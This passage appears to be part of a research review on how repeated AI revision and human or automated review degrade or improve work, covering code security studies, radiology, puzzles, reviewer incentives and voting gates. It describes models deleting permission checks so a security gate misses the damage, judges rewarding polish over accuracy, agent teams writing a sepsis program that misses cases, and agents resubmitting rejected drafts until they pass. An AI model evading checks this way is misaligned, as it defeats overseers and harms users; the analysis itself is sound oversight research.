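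Programs had an average of 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The increases get smaller, although Shukla and colleagues describe the growth as accelerating. This pattern is closer to the earlier formula for errors in a long document, which predicts a levelling off.

The results look worse than they would for ordinary code because the programs started with no known flaws, so they could only stay the same or get worse. New features also mean more code, and more code usually contains more flaws, whoever writes it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it did very badly in DELEGATE-52 too.

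Later studies found smaller effects or even improvement. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) also had GPT-4o revise programs for ten rounds. Of 96 chains of revisions, 43.7% ended with more flaws than they started with. Among chains with explicit instructions to strengthen security, 28.6% did. The researchers found the same tendency in two other models.

Feedback from a checking program seems to help. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write configuration files for cloud services and repair them up to five times. After each version, a program checked the file against a list of security rules and reported the failures to the model. The share of checks passed rose from 73% in the first version to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth.

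Individual repairs still caused regressions, which Agyekum and Santos defined as security checks that passed before a repair and failed after it. Regressions occurred in 24.8% of repairs on a broad count, but in only 5.2% on a strict count. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If two storage areas are encrypted and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted, the broad count includes it and the strict count doesn't. But the broad count also includes repairs that made nothing worse, such as when the same area was unencrypted both before and after the repair while the other was encrypted. The true rate is probably between the two.

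The repairs that caused regressions changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, and Agyekum and Santos attribute 79% of them to restructuring, in which the model added, removed or replaced whole components. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that repeated repair worked best when the model could fix a flaw with a local change to one file. Across a whole project, later rounds often dealt with the side effects of earlier ones.

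The most favourable results come from *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), in which five models reviewed and revised their own code for three rounds. Between a quarter and a third of the programs initially had security flaws. The share of secure programs rose by a net 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs, but every model had a higher share of secure programs at the end than at the start.

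These results are less contradictory than they look. Shukla's programs had no known flaws to fix, and most of the prompts asked for something other than security. In the Reflexion study, the first attempts had many flaws, and the revisions were meant to fix them. Similarly, in translation, revision helped bad drafts much more than good ones.

### When the work looks better than it is

In Shukla's experiment, the code generally looked more sophisticated after each round, even as the number of flaws grew. It also became more complex, and a 10% increase in complexity was associated with about 14% more flaws. A developer who takes elaborate code as a sign of careful work would therefore put more trust in the later versions, which had more flaws.

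Language models make a related mistake when they judge documents. They tend to rate damaged documents too highly, because a ledger with several wrong amounts still looks very much like the right ledger. Laban's team had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 100 how closely each of 9,851 documents from the round trips matched the original in meaning. The correlation between its ratings and the scores from the content-checking programs was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both ranked the documents in the same order. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, the correlation was only 0.47.

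GPT-5.4 had the original to compare with, but a reviewer late in a chain often has only the latest version and may have no way to tell that a figure has changed. This is also a reason to be cautious about the perfect accuracy scores in Wu's experiment, although a short abstract is much easier to check than a long ledger.

Repeatedly using such a judge to choose which revisions to keep can make the problem worse. If a model proposes ten versions of a paragraph and the judge favors smooth prose but misses wrong figures, it will pick the smoothest version, whether or not the figures are right. Over many rounds, the judge's score can keep rising while the paragraph becomes no more useful to a reader. In the experiment by Zhou's team on technical documents, the measured gain also depended heavily on which model did the judging.

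Chen and colleagues found evidence of this kind of failure using an automatic security checker instead of a judge. They added a gate that rejected any revision in which the checker found new flaws. With the gate, 20.8% of chains lost protection that the checker did not detect, up from 12.5% without it. Such checkers look for known patterns of bad code. If a model deletes the lines that check a user's permissions, the remaining code may match none of those patterns, so the gate lets the change through.

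It is less clear why the gate would increase hidden damage rather than just miss it. After a rejection, the model may try different changes until one passes, and deleting code is an easy way to avoid a warning. The increase could also be due to chance, since it would amount to four chains in a sample of 48, or eight in a sample of 96. The researchers also used a language model to find the hidden damage, and it may have missed some kinds of damage too.

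Their remedy was to identify the important protections before each revision, such as permission checks and the validation of user input, and to reject any version that removed or weakened them. Combined with limits on the size of each change and tests of whether the program still worked, this reduced hidden damage to 2.1% of chains. The full system was designed to discard any version with more detected flaws than the previous one, so the number never rose from one round to the next.

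## When reviewers check less or spoil better work

Nobody read the intermediate versions in the long editing chains of the previous section. Adding a human reviewer to the chain is usually a safeguard when the draft is weak. But a strong draft is harder to review well, partly because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last twenty may not read the next one closely.

### People with a chatbot and the chatbot alone

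In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do short professional tasks, such as choosing a steel supplier or writing a memo on a website test. Some worked without AI, and the rest could each use one of 13 language models. Experts in the same fields graded the results from 0 to 7. For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had answers from the models alone graded by the same standard.

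| Who did the task | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People using weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| People using the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Having a model raised people's grades, but having a better model did not raise them further. When the models worked alone, their average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation.

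The evidence for the first trend is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because it comes from only 109 answers by 11 models. Still, the difference between the two trends probably isn't due to chance. It is about 2.5 times its standard error, based on the standard errors published for each trend.

Merali concludes that people using the strongest models "actively degrade" their output. The experiment can't show this, because participants did the tasks themselves with a chatbot available, rather than reviewing a finished answer. An analyst who asked the chatbot for a formula and then wrote the memo herself never had a draft that would have earned a six, so she couldn't have made one worse. Measuring a harm rate would require grading the answer each participant got from the model before and after the participant worked on it.

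The experiment did include a real revision task, in which managers used two International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's unreliable report. But Merali left that task and the others in its group out of this comparison.

Merali also suggests that people stop once the work is good enough. That explanation fits poorly with the pay, which doubled for a grade of 5 or more. With the strongest models, many participants would have earned more by handing in the model's own answer. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than theirs, or perhaps their prompts never produced one that good. Better models did save time, about 8% for each year of progress. The findings are a reason not to assume that a better model leads to better finished work, but they are weak evidence about how reviewers change a strong draft.

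### Good advice that radiologists could not use

An experiment with radiologists comes closer to the question because it recorded their conclusions with and without the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was never given the history. The team judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

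The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions did influence them, shrinking the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Showing them the clinical history, which contained facts the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who were unsure, and worsened the judgments of those who were already confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

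Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two opinions:

log-odds after seeing the AI = own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI

The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A radiologist who uses the AI correctly has a b of 1 and counts only the evidence her own reading did not already include. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

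Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies those odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI detects only the same shadow and also reports 50%. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 50%. If she counts the shadow again, her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she counts it again but gives the AI's report half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, her odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

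Underweighting alone could not have done harm. A radiologist who moves too little towards good advice still moves in the right direction, so in the model any decision she changes as a result improves. She does worse than she would without the AI only if she double counts. Reviewers in a chain can easily double count too. If an analyst and then a manager doubt a figure because it looks high, the manager may take the analyst's comment as confirmation and cut a figure that was right.

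Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring says a slightly less accurate AI could help people more if it drew on information they had not seen.

The experiment used an older image classifier that gave probabilities, so its result may not hold for radiologists using a full written report from a current model. But low effort is unlikely to explain the result, because paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and those in the experiment did about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

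### Accepting answers that are wrong

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but people can also give it far too much. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

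In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

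| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its output was wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. More than half of the answers were wrong even without it, so some participants would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Over the whole experiment, access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised the average score, to about 51%. By the same arithmetic, it would have raised the average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time.

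So deferring to an AI can be sensible for someone answering puzzles, but it is less useful in a reviewer, whose job is to find the AI's mistakes. If reviewers treated a draft the way these people treated the chatbot, they would correct at most 20.2% of the wrong answers and spoil 7.3% of the right ones by overriding them. In a draft with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, they would fix at most about 2 and spoil 6 or 7. By the break-even condition, such a review would help only if less than about 73% of the draft's answers were right.

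This shows that over-acceptance doesn't protect a strong draft. People can accept most of its errors and still do net harm by rejecting a few of its right answers. The rates would probably differ for a real draft, though. Reviewers who rarely saw an error might override fewer answers, both right and wrong.

Rewards and feedback helped in a third experiment with 450 people. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones. By the same calculation, reviewing at these rates would help drafts that are up to about 84% right.

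But even with rewards and feedback, the chatbot's wrong answers made people less accurate. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles they did alone and 45.5% of those on which the chatbot was wrong. Most reviewers also don't get feedback like this. A manager who approves a report may not learn for months, if ever, that a figure was wrong.

Professionals readily accept AI output too. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem and write a memo to the chief executive. About 27% handed whole stages of the work to the model and kept its output with little or no change, even though they knew their performance would be evaluated. The 14% who used the model only for selected parts and directed the analysis themselves were the most accurate.

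Most of the other consultants questioned the model throughout but did not always avoid its errors. Some asked it to check its own work and then believed its confident arguments for a wrong answer. The consultants chose their own way of working, so the most accurate group may have done best because its members were better analysts.

In everyday use, it is hard to tell whether reviewers are coming to trust an AI more or checking its work less carefully. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year.

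They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have checked less closely as the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of missed or falsely diagnosed clots. The average also combines very different reviewers. Some rejected about half of the flagged clots and others accepted almost all of them, so the effect of this layer on a diagnosis depended heavily on who was on duty.

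### What a careful check costs

A reviewer who checks less as the AI improves may be responding sensibly to how she is paid. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School make this argument, summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If errors are rare, she spends nearly all her effort on work that was already right, and skipping the check almost never has consequences for her.

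A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer $5 worth of effort and finds an error 80% of the time if there is one. The company can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final work turns out to be right. If a share e of drafts contain an error, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.8 × e. She gains from checking only if

bonus > 5 / (0.8 × e)

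| Drafts with an error | Errors found in 1,000 careful checks | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | $31 |
| 5% | 40 | $125 |
| 1% | 8 | $625 |
| 0.1% | fewer than 1 | $6,250 |

When 1% of drafts contain an error, the company has to offer a $625 bonus per draft to motivate $5 worth of effort, and it pays the bonus nearly every time because nearly every draft is right. The check prevents 0.8 errors per hundred drafts. If the company could buy the check directly for $5, it would be worthwhile when an error costs more than $625, but with the bonus, an error has to cost about $78,000.

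The $78,000 depends on the form of payment. A bonus for each confirmed error would also have to be $625, but the company would pay it on only 0.8% of drafts, for an average of $5 per draft. However, such a bonus rewards reviewers for finding something to change, which earlier sections described them doing readily anyway. Many people also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of blame, which the calculation leaves out. But the first part of the argument holds under any pay scheme, because at a 1% error rate it takes 125 careful checks to find one error.

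An experiment on recruiters suggests the same. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Each earlier layer of review weakens the incentive to check carefully. If 5% of drafts contain an error and the first reviewer finds 80% of those errors, 1% of the drafts that reach the second reviewer contain one. In the table, the bonus needed for a careful check rises from $125 for the first reviewer to $625 for the second. The last reviewer is often the most senior and has the most expensive time, and she has the least chance of finding an error.

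### When someone else is also checking

Reviewers may check even less carefully because they know that other people will read the same work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Each person in a group does less than they would alone because each assumes that someone else is responsible.

A moderate loss of effort is enough to cancel the benefit of an extra reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone finds 40% of the errors. If a second reviewer joins and each then finds only 23%, together they find about 41%, assuming they are independent. With three reviewers, the gain disappears if each finds only 16%.

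Whether people relax this much depends on the setting. The code reviewers in the Lucent experiment showed no sign of it. An automatic first check may make people relax more. The economists Fahn and Li argue that people scrutinise work less when they believe the system has already checked it, and they cite evidence from evaluations in which an algorithm went first.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system, show something similar. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical and safety ones. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

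In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. Either one agent did everything, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

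With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. With Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the share was about 35 points lower. With two other models, the difference was small.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not consistently close the gap. They tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. In each case, a coder could not finish a part of the program until a reviewer approved it. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for it, did not consistently close the gap either.

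The best results came from making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before the work began. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of cases caught across all five models, compared with an ordinary team. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after allowing for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it.

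| Arrangement | Gain in points | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The single agent's advantage almost disappears in the last column. Teams did worse largely because their members were less likely to run the whole program and see what it did, and less likely to act when they saw harm. The safety lead restored those habits. The document helped too, but apparently by making each coder more cautious.

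The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it may be biased. A language model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had tested their work, noticed problems and fixed them, and it had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, teams again tended to do worse, by 3 to 17 points, but differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

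These teams divided up the writing of a program, whereas the reviewers of a report usually all read the same text, so the results may not apply directly. But a chain of reviewers could fail in a similar way. An analyst might check the figures, a lawyer the claims about competitors and a manager the tone, each approving their own part without anyone checking whether the recommendation still follows from the figures.

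### Where a person still adds something

A reviewer can improve the work of an AI that is more accurate than she is, but only if she knows when to disagree with it. Suppose an AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, the reviewer would answer 70% correctly alone, and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them is right on 97% of the questions, so review could raise accuracy to at most 97%. They disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right in about 79% of those cases, so the reviewer has to pick the right answer more often than that to beat the AI. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, the result is 80% correct, which is better than her score alone but worse than the AI's.

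*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found much the same pattern in 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Results were also significantly better for creating content than for making decisions.

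The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular review layer. It also comes from studies published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of the models in this section existed. With stronger models, the AI is presumably better alone on more tasks. Stronger models may also explain their answers better, which could make their errors easier to find, or could make their wrong answers more persuasive, as happened with some of the consultants.

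In the study by Tao's team, however, non-experts improved answers from models that were more accurate than the non-experts themselves. This may be partly because they judged one answer at a time and could keep it, whereas Merali's participants had to produce a whole piece of work.

A company can find out which pattern applies only if it records what each party thought before seeing the other's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses such records from seven studies of clinicians who first made a diagnosis alone, then saw a real or simulated AI's opinion, then made a final decision.

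The clearest gains come when the person knows something the AI does not. In the X-ray experiment, seeing the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists' own estimates still helped to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones after accounting for the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correctly combining those estimates with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them.

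People also improve weak drafts, as the earlier evidence from translation and forecasting showed. In Merali's experiment, people using the weaker models scored higher than people or those models alone. A company that measured how much its reviewers helped with a weak model would need to measure again after switching to a much stronger one.

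## How to arrange reviewers and when to stop

A reviewer who improves some things and worsens others can still be useful if a later step rejects the bad changes. The simplest such step is to compare the old and new versions and keep the better one.

### Keep the better version

Suppose a comparison accepts a share s of a reviewer's good changes and a share f of the bad ones. The recovery rate r then shrinks to rs and the harm rate h to hf, so

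settling level = rs / (rs + hf)

The reviewer in the earlier tables fixes 30% of the wrong claims and spoils 5% of the right ones, which gives a settling level of 0.857. If a comparison accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, the level rises to 0.27 / 0.28, or 0.964. A draft that is 95% right loses about three points in one pass by this reviewer without the comparison and gains 0.4 points with it.

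A comparison that doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones accepts both at the same rate, so s and f cancel and the settling level stays at 0.857. The comparison only slows the approach to that level. If a coin toss decides, each pass closes 17.5% of the remaining gap instead of 35%.

Language models can be close to that point. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of answers to questions it often got wrong. The model's own answer was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5% when one was right and one wrong. A comparison with 55.5% accuracy would raise the settling level only from 0.857 to about 0.88. The model is old, but a company can easily repeat the test on whatever model it plans to use.

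Human voters did somewhat better in an early experiment. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, built a word processor add-in that sent text to paid online workers. Some workers proposed shorter versions of wordy passages, and others voted out the bad ones. Of 126 proposals, 37 were ungrammatical. The vote removed 19 of those and also 15 of the 89 good ones, so s was 0.83 and f was 0.49. Applied to the reviewer above, a vote of that quality would give a settling level of 0.91. (The check covered grammar only, so a proposal that changed the meaning could still count as good.)

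The rule is already in commercial use. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere trained a translation model to correct drafts. One model wrote a draft, a stronger one edited it, and an LLM judge scored both. Cohere kept the draft and edit as a training example only if the edit scored clearly higher. A strict comparison makes sense here because wrongly rejecting a good edit loses one training example, whereas accepting a bad one trains the model to make similar mistakes.

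However, comparing a draft with its revision can only catch losses in the qualities being measured. When the finished model marked and corrected errors in its own drafts, its overall quality score rose from 83.6 to 84.4, but on a separate test, the share of a client's required terms that it used fell from 89.7% to 87.9%. A judge that looked only at general quality would tend to keep those edits.

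The amount of text each comparison covers also matters. Suppose the reviewer fixes six claims in a report and spoils four. Comparing the two reports as wholes means taking all ten changes or none, for a gain of at most two. Comparing claim by claim, with the same s and f as before, keeps on average 5.4 of the fixes and 0.8 of the spoiled claims, for a gain of 4.6. Claim-by-claim comparison is possible with tracked changes but mostly not with a rewritten document.

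### In series or in parallel

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared chains of online workers with the same number of people working alone. In the first task, groups of six workers described a photograph. Workers in a chain saw the best description so far, and voters decided after each attempt whether the new one was better, so the chain used the keep-the-better rule. In the other groups, workers wrote separately, and voters then picked a winner.

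Across 30 photographs, the chains' descriptions averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for those by separate workers. The chains' descriptions were also about 40% longer, and length accounted for the whole difference in ratings. This doesn't necessarily mean the raters were biased, because the task was to describe a picture factually and a longer description can hold more facts.

When the task was inventing company names, however, the average name from the chains was only slightly better (6.4 against 6.2), and people working alone produced the top-rated name for four of the six companies. Seeing earlier ideas seems to have narrowed the later ones. After the first worker put "chat" in all five names for an online chat company, the next two workers did the same.

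The third task, reading badly blurred text, shows how a chain can build on an early mistake. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." Early workers guessed "Please do ask", later ones built a polite invitation around it, and after 16 workers only 30% of the words were right. Several people working alone read the same passage almost perfectly. Over all 12 passages, the chains got 65% of the words right and the separate workers 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

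Little and colleagues suggest a mixture in which several chains run side by side and only the best continues. Soylent used another, which Bernstein's team called Find-Fix-Verify.

1. **Find:** up to ten workers mark passages that need work. A passage goes forward if at least a fifth of them agree on it.
2. **Fix:** three to five workers each rewrite that passage and can't touch the text around it.
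3. **Verify:** three to five new workers vote on the rewrites.

Workers in each step act in parallel, and the steps run in series. Finding errors is a separate step because people who both find and fix them tend to pick the easiest ones. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, inserted a single letter. Separating the search also lowers the harm rate, because nobody can rewrite a sentence that only one person flagged.

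In a proofreading test, the method found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them, even though 45% of workers' proposed corrections were ungrammatical. Its weak point was coordination between workers. In one technical sentence, a worker cut a phrase and kept the bracketed explanation, while another did the reverse a few words later. Bernstein and colleagues did not compare the method with ordinary editing, so the test shows that it can work but not that it beats a good proofreader.

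For language models, the same choice is between revising answers and generating new ones. In *Refining Over Resampling* (August 2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues had a model generate eight answers to each mathematics problem, put every answer through four rounds of criticism and correction, and took the most common result. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of problems.

| Model | Vote on eight first answers | Vote on eight revised answers |
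|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |

As the paper acknowledges, this comparison gives the revised answers more compute. Each round calls the model three times, so the revised answers took 104 calls per problem and the first answers took 8. A fair comparison would be with a vote on about a hundred fresh answers, which the paper doesn't include. Bilal and colleagues argue that extra answers soon become repetitive. On one set of competition problems, 32 answers fell into only two or three groups of similar reasoning. This gives their argument some support, but it doesn't show what a larger vote would have scored.

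Within individual chains, corrections at some stages did more harm than good, and the vote hid much of the damage. In one geometry problem, five of the eight chains ended on the right answer. A sixth had the right answer after the second and third rounds but replaced it with a wrong one in the fourth and last, so anyone relying on that chain alone would have been better off stopping after the third.

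Wen and colleagues tested people rather than AI, comparing a chain of review with a vote among people working alone, at roughly equal effort. They had 32 graduates work on 64 school mathematics questions. Some saw only the question. Others also saw two earlier answers, or those answers plus two critiques of them, and so on. All then gave their own answer. Each step took about as long as answering from scratch.

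| What the last person saw | Accuracy | Vote with the same total effort |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 66.3% | |
| Two answers | 82.5% | |
| Two answers and two critiques | 90.6% | 81.8% (five people) |
| The same and two critiques of the critiques | 93.8% | 85.9% (seven people) |

On four other kinds of question, the chain with critiques beat the five-person vote by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The smallest gap is one question out of 64, but the chain did better on all five kinds of question. These chains also started from two independent answers, so the next person could look where the two disagreed. A single chain of editors, like the one for the market report, doesn't have two independent answers to compare.

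The extra levels helped less when a language model wrote the answers and critiques. People who read two answers and two critiques by Qwen2.5-72B got 70.3% of a harder set of mathematics questions right, compared with 43.8% alone. A further level of critique lowered this to 65.6%. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model, though only by a few questions each time.

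### Who makes the changes

When a reviewer only comments, the author must compare each suggestion with the existing text. If the author adopts most of the good suggestions and few of the bad ones, s is high, f is low, and the keep-the-better formula applies. But if the author adopts every suggestion, s and f are both 1, and commenting offers no more protection than direct editing.

Human authors certainly refuse suggestions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the authors were peer reviewers for ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. A chain of five language model steps searched about half of nearly 45,000 reviews, chosen at random, for vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered and rude remarks, and sent the reviewers private suggestions. One of the steps was meant to delete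 trivial or nitpicking suggestions.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. They adopted about 12,200 of 69,800 suggestions, or 17.5%. Reviewers also adapted suggestions. For example, one had asked how a method performed "on Llama", a family of language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

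In a study by Thakkar and colleagues, two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, so the result reflects the effect of adopted suggestions rather than the effect on a typical review. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% with feedback, 30.8% without), but this is weak evidence either way, since better reviews could change which papers are accepted without changing how many.

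A much smaller 2024 experiment points in the same direction. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski report that reviews by people using one of three AI tools received average ratings of 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for reviews by people alone. Each tool also scored lower alone than with a person, and the top-rated tool was the researchers' own.

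A Microsoft team tested the opposite arrangement, with human critics and a model as the author. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked 411 finance professionals to compare three AI-written answers to each of 520 questions about companies. The professionals chose the best answer and wrote what would improve it. This took under five minutes a question, while the team estimates that an expert would take two to four hours to write an answer. A model then revised the answers, using a summary of the comments in one version and only the choice of best answer in the other.

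Another 100 professionals rated the winning answers to 50 questions before and after revision, without knowing which was which. The average rating rose from 6.87 out of 10 to 7.33 when the model revised with the comments, and to 7.29 when it had only the votes. So the comments added almost nothing measurable beyond the votes. They could even hinder revision. For one question, the model given only the votes cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the version guided by comments kept much of the digression.

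The averages combine different results for weak and strong answers. The weakest answers gained up to four points, those rated 7 or 8 barely changed, and those rated 9 or 10 fell by 2.2. Some of that fall is probably chance, because each question had only about ten raters, and an answer they happened to rate unusually high would tend to score lower in any other version. But 2.2 points is a lot, and Ling and colleagues attribute it to needless restructuring that made specific answers vaguer. The original had the highest average of the three versions for 18 of the 50 questions, so keeping the better version would have helped here too.

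The professionals rated how useful the answers seemed, but nobody checked whether revision had introduced false figures. None of the experts edited answers directly. A proper comparison of commenting and editing would have the same people do both, on different drafts.

### What several gates let through

A reviewer can approve bad work or block good work, and adding reviewers reduces one error but increases the other. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in 1986 by comparing organisations in which every layer must approve a project with those in which any one layer's approval is enough.

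Suppose 700 of 1,000 drafts are good, and each gate approves 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones, independently of the other gates.

| Rule | Good drafts approved | Bad drafts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 630 | 90 |
| Both of two | 567 | 27 |
| All of three | 510 | 8 |
| Any one of three | 699 | 197 |
| At least two of three | 680 | 65 |

The first gate blocks 210 bad drafts and 70 good ones. The second blocks another 63 of each. The third blocks 19 bad drafts and 57 good ones, so it is worth adding only if letting a bad draft through does at least three times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is surely true for a drug label but probably not for an internal memo. The trade-off is worse when more of the drafts are good. If 950 of the 1,000 are good, even the first gate blocks 95 good drafts to stop 35 bad ones.

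Requiring approval from two of three reviewers lets through fewer bad drafts and rejects fewer good ones than relying on a single reviewer, but it takes three times as much reading. The advantage depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three approve and reject the same drafts, they do no better than one, and an earlier section showed that panels of language models can come close to this.

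Rejection is rarely final. If an author resubmits a bad draft with only cosmetic changes and each review starts afresh, the draft gets through within three attempts 66% of the time. An AI agent can resubmit within seconds, and within ten attempts the draft would get through 97% of the time. Limiting the number of attempts helps. The ICLR system could send its suggestions only if they passed automatic tests, and after two failures it sent nothing.

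### When to stop

One common rule is to stop when the edits become small. The rule is easy to apply, and the abstracts in the polishing experiment stopped changing much within a few rounds. But a text can stop changing while it still contains errors, and even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Counting errors is a little better as a way to decide when to stop. To make training data, Kocmi's team had one model mark the errors in a translation and another fix them, and repeated this until no major error remained or ten rounds had passed. The limit matters because an overly strict judge may keep finding errors indefinitely, but a lenient one will still stop the process too soon.

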